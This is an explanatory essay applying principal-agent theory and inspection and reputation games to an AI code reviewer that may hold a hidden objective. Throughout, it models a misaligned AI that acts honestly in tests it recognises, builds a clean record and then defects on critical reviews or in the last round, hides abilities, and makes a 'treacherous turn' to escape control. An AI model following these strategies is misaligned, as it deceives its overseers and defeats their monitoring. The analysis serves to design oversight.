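# Game-theoretic models of delegation to AI systems with hidden objectives

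## What counts as defection when a task is delegated to an AI?

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party delegates a task to another whose aims may differ from its own and whose conduct it can only partly observe. Economists developed it for employers and employees, insurers and policyholders, and shareholders and managers. AI researchers now apply it to AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They combine it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how likely such a system is to act against whoever delegated the task.

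Suppose a software company has an AI system review programmers' code changes, and any change the system approves goes into the product. The company is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Training may have given the agent the company's objective, which is to catch flaws, or a different objective that it could advance by letting certain flaws through. The agent's type is whether its objective is aligned or misaligned with the company's. A hidden objective is one that guides the agent's choices but that the company cannot observe directly.

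The company has two problems. It cannot see the agent's type before handing over the work, which economists call adverse selection, and it cannot see what the agent does while reviewing, which they call moral hazard. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, distinguishes the two by timing. Under adverse selection the two sides know different things before they agree terms, while under moral hazard they start out equally informed and the agent then acts unobserved. Both names come from insurance, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, preferred the plainer "hidden information" and "hidden action".

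Watching results does not solve either problem because, as Arrow pointed out, the outcome depends partly on the agent's action and partly on chance. A flaw that reaches customers may have slipped past a careful review, and a month without trouble may only mean that the programmers made few mistakes. Arrow also described an intermediate case that fits code review fairly well, in which the principal sees the agent's action but not the observation it was based on. The company has a log of every approval but does not know what the system had detected in the code when it approved.

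### The same flaw from two causes

Defection is an action the agent takes in pursuit of its own objective against the principal's interest. Harm from error or lack of ability, with no conflicting objective behind it, is an accident. If an approved change turns out to contain a serious security hole, the system may have misread the code, which would be an accident, or it may have let the hole through because doing so served its objective, which would be defection. The faulty code is identical either way. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition* distinguishes harms in this way. One of its made-up entries gives a summarising system a 0.018 chance of misrepresenting findings through misunderstanding and a 0.002 chance of doing so strategically, with $5,000 of damage in either case.

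The distinction between ordinary errors and defection matters because tests give weaker evidence about defection. Ordinary errors do not depend on whether anyone is running a test. If the agent passes 300 test reviews drawn at random from the company's normal work, an error rate of 1% becomes hard to believe, since an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300). To draw the same conclusion about defection, the company must also assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work. A misaligned agent that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could do 300 honest reviews and still defect on the first real one. Another 300 tests of the same kind would make the estimate of the error rate more precise but might barely change the estimate of the defection rate.

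Some cases are borderline. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe Ted, who removes race from the data for a résumé-screening system and finds that the system has picked up substitutes for it, such as names and addresses, from biased records. This looks like an accident, because nothing in the story requires the system to have an objective at odds with Ted's. They also describe Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement, which increases political polarisation. In one version of the story, Mark learns of the effect and carries on. This is not defection, because defection is always relative to a particular principal, and the system has served Mark perfectly well while harming other people. In another version, the system is the same but Mark is dismayed by its effect. He has given it too narrow a goal, but he knows what that goal is and can change it, so models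 of hidden objectives don't really apply to his case.

The Delegation Risk Framework is inconsistent about whether defection requires intent. Its *Glossary* at one point describes defection as intentional deviation, but its page on decomposition includes any system that in effect optimises for something other than the principal's interests. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal shopping agents, does not require intent or assume that the agent has a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). It tests whether the agent recommends higher prices, on average, to richer users than to poorer ones. The clearest case is an agent that does this after the user has told it not to.

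The wider reading seems better for estimating probabilities. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and that is enough for making a forecast. The wider reading does blur the line between defection and accident. A reviewer trained on lax examples might approve too much everywhere, which could be called an objective or a bad habit. A reasonable way to decide is to check whether the bad approvals follow a pattern. If they cluster where they would serve some identifiable goal, or where a human is unlikely to look, then assuming a goal improves prediction. If they are scattered evenly, it is enough to call them errors.

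### A game with an unknown player

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to them, the information each has when choosing, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. In the code review, the company can accept an approval or have an engineer re-check it. The agent can choose good (an honest review) or bad (approving a flaw that serves its objective). Only the agent knows its objective.

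In a hypothetical example, a re-check costs the company 1 and always finds the flaw, while a flaw that ships costs it 100. A misaligned agent gets 5 if the flaw ships, loses 20 if the engineer catches it, and gets 0 from an honest review. An aligned agent always reviews honestly. The prior probability that the agent is misaligned, before the company has seen any evidence, is m.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose m is 0.5%, the company never re-checks, and a misaligned agent always chooses bad. The company's expected loss per review is 0.5% of 100, or 0.5, which is less than the cost of a re-check. The misaligned agent gets 5, and would get 0 if it switched. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which a misaligned agent defects every time.

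If m rises to 10%, the expected loss is 10, so the company prefers to re-check everything. But then a misaligned agent does better by choosing good, and once it always chooses good, the re-checks waste money. No pair of fixed choices is therefore an equilibrium. In the remaining equilibrium, both sides choose at random in the right proportions, which is one way a model can produce a probability of defection between 0 and 1.

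The analysis so far has taken the list of possible payoffs and the value of m as given. Before the late 1960s, game theory had no good way to handle a player whose payoffs the others do not know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the difficulty to an infinite regress. The company's choice depends on its beliefs about the agent's payoffs, the agent's choice depends on its beliefs about the company's beliefs, and so on without end.

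Harsanyi modelled unknown payoffs by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Chance draws each player's type, which fixes its payoffs and what it knows. Each player learns only its own type, but everybody knows the odds of the lottery. Ordinary game theory can then handle the unknown payoff function as a random draw with known probabilities. His example was two competing firms setting prices without knowing each other's costs. The same method covers doubts about ability, because an action a player cannot take can be treated as one with a payoff so bad that the player would never choose it. A company that is unsure whether its reviewer could recognise an exploitable flaw can therefore include that ability in the reviewer's type.

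Harsanyi also described the lottery as chance drawing the players from hypothetical populations of mixed types. For an AI system, the natural population is the set of systems that a similar training process might have produced, a fraction m of them misaligned. Nobody has measured this fraction by repeating the training many times, so m is a degree of belief. The requirement that both sides share the same odds is also strong. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* notes that the relation between solutions of this kind and the theory of personal probability has been controversial, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a code reviewer to share its employer's estimate of m. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs are mutually inconsistent.

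### From objectives to a probability

Once objectives are types, the probability of defection splits into two factors. Let E be the evidence about the agent, s the situation in which it acts, and o an objective it might have. Then

$$P(\text{defection} \mid E, s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid E) \times P(\text{defection} \mid o, s)$$

For each possible objective, the formula multiplies the probability that the agent has it, given the evidence, by the probability that an agent with that objective would defect in this situation. It then adds up the results. The formula assumes that once the objective is known, the evidence provides no further information about what the agent will do.

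The simplest case has two types of agent, aligned and misaligned. Suppose that, before any evidence, the probability m that the agent is misaligned is 10%, and that 20% of misaligned agents would defect on this review. Aligned agents never defect, because any harm they do counts as an accident. The probability of defection is therefore 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.02, or 2%.

The 20% figure can be an average over different objectives. Suppose the misaligned 10% consists of 6% with an objective that leads to defection in 30% of ordinary reviews, and 4% with an objective that does so in 5% of them. The total risk of defection is then 1.8% plus 0.2%, which is still 2%. In a review where much more is at stake, the second objective might lead to defection 80% of the time while the first stays at 30%. The total would then be 1.8% plus 3.2%, or 5%. The risk has more than doubled because the situation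 changed, even though the company has learnt nothing new about its agent.

The reviewer can also approve bad work by accident. If, when it is not defecting, it lets a serious flaw through by mistake 3% of the time, the chance of a bad approval is 2% from defection plus 3% of the remaining 98% from mistakes, or about 4.9%. The company observes only the total. After one bad approval, with no other evidence, it should put the chance of defection at about 40% (2 divided by 4.94).

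The two kinds of harm also add up differently over many reviews. If errors are independent and occur in 2% of reviews, the chance of at least one in 100 reviews is about 87%. Defection has the same 2% average rate if the agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned (m = 10%) and a misaligned agent defects independently on a fifth of reviews. But the agent's type does not change from one review to the next, so the chance of any defection in 100 reviews is just under 10%. The company should expect about twenty defections if the agent is misaligned and none if it is aligned, so the overall average of two describes neither case.

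### Where the theory came from, and what training changes

*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) gave the problem its standard form. The agent chooses an act, which together with random circumstances determines a payoff, and the agent receives a fee out of that payoff. The principal sets the fee schedule in advance, expecting the agent to choose whatever act is best for itself under that schedule. If the principal could observe the act, it could insist on the one it wanted.

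In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) identified three costs of delegation: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of its own good conduct, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still depart from the principal's interest. In the code review, the engineer's re-checks are monitoring and the flaws that ship anyway are residual loss. The AI has no obvious counterpart to the agent's guarantees, though a developer that pays for an outside audit comes close. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) showed that in his model any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

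AI researchers came to this literature because it is difficult to write down what a system should do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield for the parallel between specifying a reward for an AI and designing incentives for an employee. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the same economic framework as the basis of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers a person's objective from interacting with them. The parallel now extends to groups of AI systems, as in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026).

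The parallel with Holmstrom's model is imperfect. In that model the agent values money and dislikes effort, and the principal knows this from the start and only has to decide how to pay. Much of the theory, including the agency rent (what an agent earns above its next best option because the principal cannot fully observe it), depends on knowing what the agent values. Korinek and Balwit point out that economists take both parties' goals as given and look for incentives, while people who build AI systems have to produce the goals. They identify three steps that can go wrong: the principal has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions. A hidden objective, as used here, arises mostly at the second step, when the system ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its makers tried to convey.

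Korinek and Balwit also argue that the two problems are more alike than they look. A principal uses incentives when it can't rewrite the agent, and programmers too work around systems they can only partly change. Human principals do some rewriting as well. Parents instil goals in their children, and Arrow observed that physicians stay honest largely because of an ethic they absorb during their education. So the difference is one of degree, though it is large. Training shapes an AI system's objectives much more than any employer shapes an employee's, and its results are harder to inspect.

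Adverse selection also means something different when the agent is an AI. In insurance, bad risks come forward because the policy suits them. An AI system is instead selected in training, which favours whatever behaviour scored well, and a system can score well with an objective other than the intended one. The company in the example probably bought an already trained reviewer from a developer and added its own instructions. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that an AI system inherits goals from different sources, some of which contradict one another. An employer worried about a new hire can look back over previous hires, but a company with a newly trained reviewer has few comparable systems to count. It therefore has to base its value of m largely on what it knows, or can find out, about how the developer trained this one.

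## How do incentives become a probability of defection?

Besides m, the company needs to know how likely a misaligned agent is to defect in a given situation. It can use game theory to derive this probability from what each side stands to gain or lose. The standard model is the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the game's applications.

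The code-review game is a simple case, and we can replace its numbers with letters. An inspection (a re-check by an engineer) costs the company c, and a flaw the agent deliberately lets through does damage D if the company accepts the review. The agent gains g from an undetected defection and loses L if it defects and the company inspects. Each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. We assume for now that the agent is certainly misaligned.

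| | Company inspects | Company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses good | agent 0, company −c | agent 0, company 0 |
| Agent chooses bad | agent −L, company −c | agent g, company −D |

As long as c is smaller than D, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. Let p be the probability that the company inspects and q the probability that the agent chooses bad. Choosing bad gives the agent (1 − p)g − pL on average. If that is above zero the agent always defects, and if it is below zero the agent never does. The agent is only willing to mix when the two options are worth exactly the same. Likewise, the company pays c if it inspects and loses qD on average if it accepts, so it is only willing to mix when those are equal. Solving the two conditions gives

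$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+L} \qquad\qquad q^* = \frac{c}{D}$$

If g = 4, L = 16, c = 1 and D = 50, the company inspects 4/20, or 20%, of reviews, and the agent defects on 1/50, or 2%, of them. If the penalty L rises to 36, the inspection rate falls to 4/40, or 10%, but the defection rate stays at 2%.

The agent's probability of defecting depends only on the company's payoffs because 2% is the only rate at which the company is indifferent between inspecting and accepting. If the agent defected on 3% of reviews, the company would lose 1.5 on average by accepting, so it would inspect everything and the agent would do better to stop defecting. At 1%, the company would lose only 0.5 by accepting, so it would never inspect and the agent would do better to defect every time. A harsher penalty makes the agent more cautious at any given inspection rate, but in equilibrium the company inspects less, until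 defecting is exactly as attractive as it was before.

### When only some agents are misaligned

Suppose again that only a share m of agents is misaligned. The company cares about the overall defection rate, which is m times the rate among misaligned agents.

If m is 1%, never inspecting costs the company at most 1% of 50, or 0.5, which is less than the price of an inspection. The company therefore never inspects, so misaligned agents always defect and the overall defection rate is 1%.

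If m is 30% and misaligned agents always defected, accepting would cost 15 per review and the company would inspect everything. Misaligned agents therefore have to hold back until the overall rate is down to 2%, which means that each of them defects 6.7% of the time (2 divided by 30). The company inspects 20% of reviews, as before. In general,

$$P(\text{defection}) = \min\left(m, \frac{c}{D}\right)$$

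When m is 10%, misaligned agents defect 20% of the time. These figures are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Nobody has measured g, L, c or D for a real AI reviewer.

By this formula, better training that cut m from 30% to 10% would change neither the overall defection rate nor the inspection rate, because the remaining misaligned agents would defect three times as often. Further improvement would reduce defection only once m fell below 2%. This is the same effect as with the penalty, and it depends just as much on both sides adjusting fully to each other.

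### The dispute over penalties

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, applied this reasoning to crime. In his game, the police choose whether to enforce the speed limit and drivers choose whether to break it. He proved that, in equilibrium, a higher fine doesn't change how often drivers speed but makes the police enforce the limit less often. Making lawful behaviour more rewarding has the same effect.

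Tsebelis called the more usual view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats a rational opponent as part of nature. The chance of rain is the same whether or not people stay at home, but the police relax enforcement when people obey the law. He also considered hierarchies, which are closer to delegation. He argued that higher levels of an organisation would raise rewards and penalties to save on monitoring rather than to reduce disobedience. To reduce disobedience, they would have to change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. In the code review, halving the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would halve the defection rate to 1%.

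Tsebelis was attacking a view that goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose model of crime takes the chance of detection as fixed. Suppose the company's budget fixes the inspection rate at 15% of reviews. With L = 16, defecting is worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1, so a misaligned agent always defects. With L = 36, it is worth −2, so the agent never does. The size of the penalty therefore determines whether the agent defects when the inspection rate is fixed. Tsebelis and Becker disagree mainly about whether inspection rates respond to behaviour, and the answer could easily differ between a company that sets its inspection budget once a year and one that revises it every week.

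Tsebelis's result also requires that the penalty not change the company's own payoffs. Suppose catching a defection is worth r to the company, perhaps because the evidence helps it get a better system from the developer. The equilibrium defection rate is then c/(D + r). If a harsher response to defection also raises r from 0 to 50, the defection rate falls from 2% to 1%.

Field evidence doesn't settle the matter. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review as indirect support because it found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This support is weak because, as he also noted, legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which would hide a deterrent effect in the statistics.

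Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for money at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief and collect a reward for catching one. Each person made 30 decisions, half under a low penalty and half under a high one, and which penalty came first varied between experiments.

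A successful theft gained the thief 5 points. A thief who was inspected had a net loss of 1 point under the low penalty and 20 points under the high one. The equilibrium inspection rates are therefore 5/6 (83%) and 5/25 (20%). The equilibrium theft rate is 50% in both cases because it depends only on the inspectors' payoffs, which stayed the same.

Both theft and inspection fell when the penalty rose, and theft responded more strongly. Inspection fell by less than Tsebelis predicted. People inspected more and stole less than the theory predicts under the high penalty, and did the reverse under the low one. This counts against the claim that penalties have no effect on behaviour, at least for people playing over a few dozen rounds. It does not support the simple deterrence model either, because the inspectors also responded to the penalty.

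### Committing to an inspection rate

The models so far assume that neither side can commit to a policy in advance. A principal that can commit keeps to its policy even when it would later prefer not to. Tsebelis thought his result would hold even if the police moved first. He correctly reasoned that if they chose an inspection rate above the equilibrium one, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to inspect less, but police who had committed to the higher rate would keep to it.

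*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) studies an inspector who leads by announcing a random inspection policy in advance. The other player cannot openly threaten to break its word, because it has promised to behave. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also describes this kind of leadership as natural for inspection problems, and von Stengel later gave a short proof of what it achieves.

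Suppose the company commits to inspecting 21% of reviews. Defecting is then worth 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.2 to a misaligned agent, which is worse than an honest review. The agent never defects, and the company pays only for its inspections, at an average of 0.21 per review. The closer the rate is to 20%, the closer the cost gets to 0.2. (At exactly 20% the agent is indifferent. von Stengel shows that it still complies in the only equilibrium that survives, because the company could always force the issue by inspecting a tiny bit more.)

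Without commitment, the company's average cost is 1, of which 0.2 comes from inspecting 20% of reviews and 0.8 from defections on the reviews it accepts. With commitment, the company inspects at almost the same rate but avoids the damage from defections. The agent gets 0 on average either way.

Commitment also changes what the company should do when misaligned agents are rare. With m at 1%, a company that cannot commit accepts everything and loses 0.5 per review, while one that can commit loses about 0.2. Committing is worthwhile whenever m × 50 exceeds 0.2, so whenever m is above 0.4%.

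The policy is hard to sustain because, once it works, every inspection finds an honest review. A manager could reasonably ask why engineers spend a fifth of their time on checks that never find anything. If the agent expects the company to give in to that argument, the deterrent is gone and the 2% equilibrium returns. Von Stengel imagines letting a roulette wheel, or another random device whose probability others can verify, decide when to inspect. For an AI reviewer, this could be software that selects reviews at random and that managers cannot override.

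The agent also has to know about the policy. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), which deals with first movers in general and not with inspection, finds that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's choice can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose the agent gets an imperfect report of the inspection rate and is already confident that the rate is 21%. It will attribute any lower reading to noise, so the company can save money by quietly lowering the rate. An agent that realises this has no reason to be confident that the rate is 21%.

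A limited number of inspections creates another gap. Suppose the company can make one inspection for every two reviews and the agent can see when the company has used it. With g = 4 and L = 16, under von Stengel's formula, the company inspects the first review with probability 1/6. The agent behaves honestly on the first review. If the company inspects that review, the agent can safely defect on the second. If not, the inspection is still available and the agent behaves honestly again. The agent therefore defects with probability 1/6 despite the commitment. The company could avoid this by hiding which reviews it has inspected. It could then pick one of the two at random, and a 50% chance of inspection on each would be more than enough to deter the agent.

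Finally, the defection rate depends on whose payoffs the inspector is maximising. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that when inspectors move first, stronger incentives for them can lead to more offences. This could happen, for example, with a separate inspection team that loses 1 per inspection and bears only 1 of the 50 in damage from each undetected flaw. Without a bonus, the team does best by committing to inspect just over 20% of reviews, which prevents all defection and gives it a payoff of about −0.2 per review. With a bonus of 5 for every defection it catches, it does better by inspecting just under 20%. The agent then always defects, and the team gains 0.2 × 4 from catching it and loses 0.8 × 1 from the flaws it misses, for a payoff of about 0. The bonus therefore raises the defection rate from zero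 to 100%.

### What a mixed-strategy probability means

It may seem implausible that a misaligned agent would decide whether to defect at random, with a 1 in 50 chance of defecting. Many AI systems sample their outputs randomly, but nothing obvious would set the odds to c/D. The agent also has no reason to prefer those odds, since in equilibrium it is indifferent between good and bad.

The usual game-theoretic defence of randomising is that it stops an opponent from guessing what you will do. A penalty taker who always shot left would be easy to stop. In 1973 Harsanyi offered a different interpretation, which economists call purification. In his account, each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next for reasons that only that player knows. Each player does whatever is best at the time, without needing to randomise, but the choices look random to the other player.

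Suppose an honest review is worth between −0.1 and 0.1 to the agent, with every value equally likely, instead of exactly 0. The value might depend on details of the code that the company cannot see. The cost of an inspection also varies, between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on how busy the engineers are, and only the company knows it on the day. In equilibrium, the agent defects on the roughly 1.9% of reviews where honesty is worth least to it, and the company inspects on the roughly 20.5% of occasions when inspection costs least. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the two rates approach 2% and 20%. Tsebelis describes the same idea with a population in which police officers meet drivers, and payoffs vary slightly within each group.

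On this reading, the 2% measures what the company doesn't know about the agent's circumstances. Someone who could see every detail might be able to predict each defection with certainty. (Much larger uncertainty about the agent's gain is a separate problem, and it can change the estimate considerably.)

Purification explains how definite choices can look random, but not how the two sides would arrive at these rates. The agent would have to know roughly what inspections and flaws cost the company, or something would have to adjust its behaviour over time. Tsebelis points out that players who simply switch to whichever choice has had the higher payoff can reach the same equilibrium. Neither condition holds for an AI system whose behaviour is fixed after training and doesn't depend on how often the company inspects. If it defects on 5% of reviews regardless, the company faces a fixed risk, as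 it does with the weather. The company should inspect every review, and the agent will still defect on 5% of them. The c/D formula only applies to an agent that anticipates the company's policy, or one that its developer keeps retraining in response to that policy.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

In all of these calculations, the agent takes the better option every time, even if it is better by only a hair. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a gentler rule in 1995, under which players make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In its most common form, the logit response, the probability of defecting is

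$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda\Delta)}$$

Here Δ is the agent's expected payoff from a bad review minus its expected payoff from a good one, and λ measures how precisely it chooses between them. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, so half its reviews are bad whatever its objective, and those bad reviews would be accidents. As λ grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the option with the higher expected payoff.

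If the company inspects 25% of reviews, Δ is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 16 = −1. A perfectly precise agent would never defect. Under the logit response, the probability of defection is 27% at λ = 1 and 0.7% at λ = 5. λ can be interpreted only relative to the payoff units, because multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying λ by five.

The rule can also be applied to both sides at once, so that each responds imperfectly to the other's actual behaviour. There is no simple formula for the result, but solving the equations numerically for the original example, with a certainly misaligned agent, gives these defection rates:

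| Precision of both sides | Penalty L = 16 | Penalty L = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| λ = 5 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Perfect | 2% | 2% |

With imprecise players, a higher penalty does reduce defection. It also reduces inspection, from about 42% to 28% at λ = 1, so both rates move in the same direction as in the Leipzig experiments. Rauhut and Junker simulated a different kind of random error and similarly concluded that punishment works because human rationality is limited. If more capable AI agents choose more precisely, penalties might deter them less than they deter people, at least where the company cannot commit to an inspection rate.

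Imprecision also creates a risk for a company that can commit to an inspection rate, if it chooses one only just high enough to make honesty the agent's better option. At a rate of 21%, defecting is only slightly worse than honesty for the agent (Δ = −0.2), and at λ = 5 the agent would still defect 27% of the time. The company would lose an average of almost 11 per review, far more than the 1 per review it would pay to inspect everything. Raising the rate to 28% lowers Δ to −1.6 and the probability of defection to about 0.03%, for an average total cost of roughly 0.29 per review.

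## How much does a record of good behaviour show?

So far the company has judged each review on its own, with a fixed m. In practice it may have used the same reviewer for months, and a long run of honest reviews ought to be some evidence that the reviewer is aligned. How strong that evidence is depends on what a misaligned reviewer would have done over the same period.

Let γ be the probability that a misaligned agent chooses good on any one review, and keep the assumption that an aligned agent always does. If the choices are independent, the chance that the agent is misaligned and still produces n clean reviews in a row is m × γⁿ. The chance that it is aligned and does so is 1 − m. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first by the sum of the two:

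$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid n \text{ clean reviews}) = \frac{m\gamma^n}{m\gamma^n + 1 - m}$$

With m at 10% and γ at 0.9, twenty clean reviews reduce the probability that the agent is misaligned to 1.3%. With γ at 1, the probability stays at 10% however many clean reviews there are. In this case, called pooling, a misaligned agent behaves exactly as an aligned one would, so the company cannot use its behaviour to tell which it is. As γ rises from 0.9 towards 1, the number of clean reviews the company needs grows quickly.

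| Misaligned agent chooses good (γ) | Clean reviews needed to go from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 239 |
| 0.999 | 2,397 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Only reviews that somebody has checked count towards n. If engineers re-check a random fifth of the work, the company gets 20 observations from 100 reviews, plus any weak evidence from customers not complaining.

The company doesn't know γ either. Suppose half of misaligned agents are careless (γ = 0.9) and half are patient (γ = 1). Twenty clean reviews then lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 5.9%, and further clean reviews can't lower it below 5.3%. The record has ruled out most of the careless agents, so if the reviewer is misaligned, it is now about 89% likely to be patient, which is presumably the kind the company should worry about more.

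### Why a misaligned agent would behave well

A misaligned agent has an obvious reason to behave well in a test it recognises, and Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, conclude that such a test is worthless. (Tests that the agent can't recognise are another matter.)

Real work is different because an agent gives up a real gain each time it behaves well, so it needs to expect some later benefit. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can communicate reliability, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. An enemy therefore has a reason to be useful. It stays reliable as long as its credibility is worth more than what it could gain by betrayal, and betrays the other person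 when the stakes are high enough.

The code review example can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Nine reviews in ten are routine, and a misaligned agent gains 1 by defecting on a routine review. The other one in ten concerns a critical system, and defecting on it gains the agent 20. The company discovers any defection afterwards and removes the agent. Even a well-behaved agent has only an 80% chance of still being there for the next review.

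Let V be the agent's expected payoff if it waits for a critical review to defect, calculated before it sees which type of review comes next. Then V = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V is about 7.1. On a routine review, waiting is worth 0.8 × 7.1, or 5.7, and defecting is worth 1, so the agent behaves. On a critical review, waiting is still worth 5.7 but defecting is worth 20, so the agent defects.

γ is 1 on routine work and 0 on critical work. A thousand clean routine reviews leave the probability of misalignment at 10%, while a single clean critical review brings it to zero, provided the agent has no bigger opportunity to wait for. A company that spot-checks only routine work could therefore build up an impressive record that provides almost no evidence about whether the agent is aligned.

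Later economists found much the same pattern in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe it as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy delays using information to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly. An AI system could in principle hide an ability in the same way, and a record of modest performance would then be no better as evidence of what it can do.

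### How little doubt is enough

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which reputation might be expected to collapse because both sides know when the game will end. A chain store faces one potential competitor after another. If a competitor enters the market, the chain can share the market, for a payoff of 0, or start a price war, for a payoff of −1. The chain does best when the competitor stays out.

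The chain gains nothing by fighting the first few entrants to scare off the rest, though this seems the obvious strategy. When the last competitor arrives, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the last competitor will enter whatever happened before. Fighting the second-last competitor therefore achieves nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

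Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the chain enjoys price wars, and the argument no longer held. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because competitors may think it is that kind of chain. In their worked case, the probability that the chain enjoys price wars is 10%, and a competitor that enters gains half a unit if the chain shares the market and loses half a unit if it fights. While more than four competitors remain, even an ordinary chain would fight any that entered. So nobody enters, and the competitors' estimate of the probability stays at 10%.

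The third competitor from the end does enter. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary chain fights it with probability 1/3, and if the chain fights, the estimated probability that it is not ordinary rises to 25%. An ordinary chain always gives way to the last entrant. The chain's behaviour is informative only in this final stretch, once an ordinary chain has started to choose at random.

In the code review, honest work corresponds to the price war, because a misaligned agent gives up something now to gain a reputation. The big difference is that the type worth imitating is common, since with m at 10% the company already thinks the agent is 90% likely to be aligned. If we put 90% into Kreps and Wilson's formulas and leave the other numbers unchanged, the imitator never needs to choose at random and behaves perfectly in every round before the last. The analogy is loose, since a company hiring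 a reviewer isn't much like a shop entering a market. The result is still uncomfortable, because the more the company trusts the agent at the start, the longer a misaligned one can keep up a perfect imitation.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions by modelling a different kind of doubt about a firm. In their model, the firm always finds price wars unprofitable in themselves, but its rivals think it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. This seems closer to the case of an AI system, which people may suspect of just doing what its training taught it. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when more rounds remain and when the firm puts more weight on the future. If the firm puts too little weight on the future, it doesn't build a reputation at all.

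### The timing of defection

Suppose an agent would gain G by defecting now. If it waits, the gain grows by a factor a, but the agent is still in place next round only with probability s. The expected gain from waiting one round is s × a × G, so the agent does better by waiting when a × s is greater than 1. If s = 0.8, the agent waits when a = 1.5, because the product is 1.2, but defects now when a = 1.2, because the product is 0.96.

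(If being trusted also brings the agent something each round, as it does for the chain store, the bar is lower. A benefit worth a tenth of G would be enough to make the second agent wait for a while too.)

The agent will certainly defect in the last round, however long its clean record, because it has nothing left to wait for. If the company knows which review is the last, it can re-check that one, but the review before it then becomes the agent's last chance to defect. Keeping the agent unsure of when its work will end is probably better.

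Over ten rounds, the impatient agent, with a = 1.2, defects in the first round for a gain of 1. The patient agent, with a = 1.5, behaves for nine rounds and defects in the tenth if it is still there, which happens 13% of the time (0.8 to the power 9). Its gain by then is about 38. If m is 10%, the company has a 1.3% chance of ever suffering a defection with the patient agent, compared with 10% with the impatient one. But if the damage is proportional to the agent's gain, the expected damage is about five times higher with the patient agent.

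If there is no last round and a × s always stays above 1, waiting always beats defecting, so the agent never defects. It will defect only if growth slows down. When s is 0.8, the agent defects as soon as the next round's growth falls below 25%. If growth is 50%, 40%, 30% and then 20%, it waits three times and then defects, even though its gain would have kept rising. So a company that stops giving its reviewer new responsibilities, perhaps out of caution, might bring the defection forward.

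### The treacherous turn

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "treacherous turn" to the most worrying version of this pattern, in which an AI system conceals its objective while people can still stop it and acts on it once they no longer can. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a machine built to make paperclips. The machine complies with its observers, who would turn it off if it did anything unusual, until it can escape their control.

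In the timing rule, the agent's gain is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. A weak system would almost certainly fail, so its gain is tiny but can grow very fast. If its chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, that alone makes a equal to 2. The chance can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out, and the turn comes when it does.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to King Lear, who divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how much each says she loves him. The comparison makes imitation look easier than it is, because the daughters give up nothing by declaring their love, whereas the misaligned reviewer has to catch flaws it could have let through to build its reputation.

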